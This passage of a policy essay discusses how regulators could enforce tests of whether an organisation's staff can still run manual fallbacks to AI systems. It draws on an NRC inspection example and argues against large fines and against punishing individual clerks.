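Outside graders achieve little if failure has no consequences. NRC inspectors once found a guard who had been asleep on duty for more than half an hour. They recorded a minor violation that required no written response, and the NRC still rated the plant as meeting its security objectives. Under Shelby's stricter approach, a firm whose staff can't operate a fallback must stop claiming to have one. A regulator could also bar an organisation that fails from cutting trained staff or moving more of the work to AI until it passes a second test, perhaps three months later.

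Large fines would probably encourage managers to hide problems or lobby for easier tests. Punishing individual clerks would be worse. Perez notes that oversight rules often shift blame onto frontline staff who have no real control over the system, and a clerk who expects to be punished for a slow morning has a strong incentive to consult an AI model on a private phone. Graders could publish the organisation's overall result without naming anyone.
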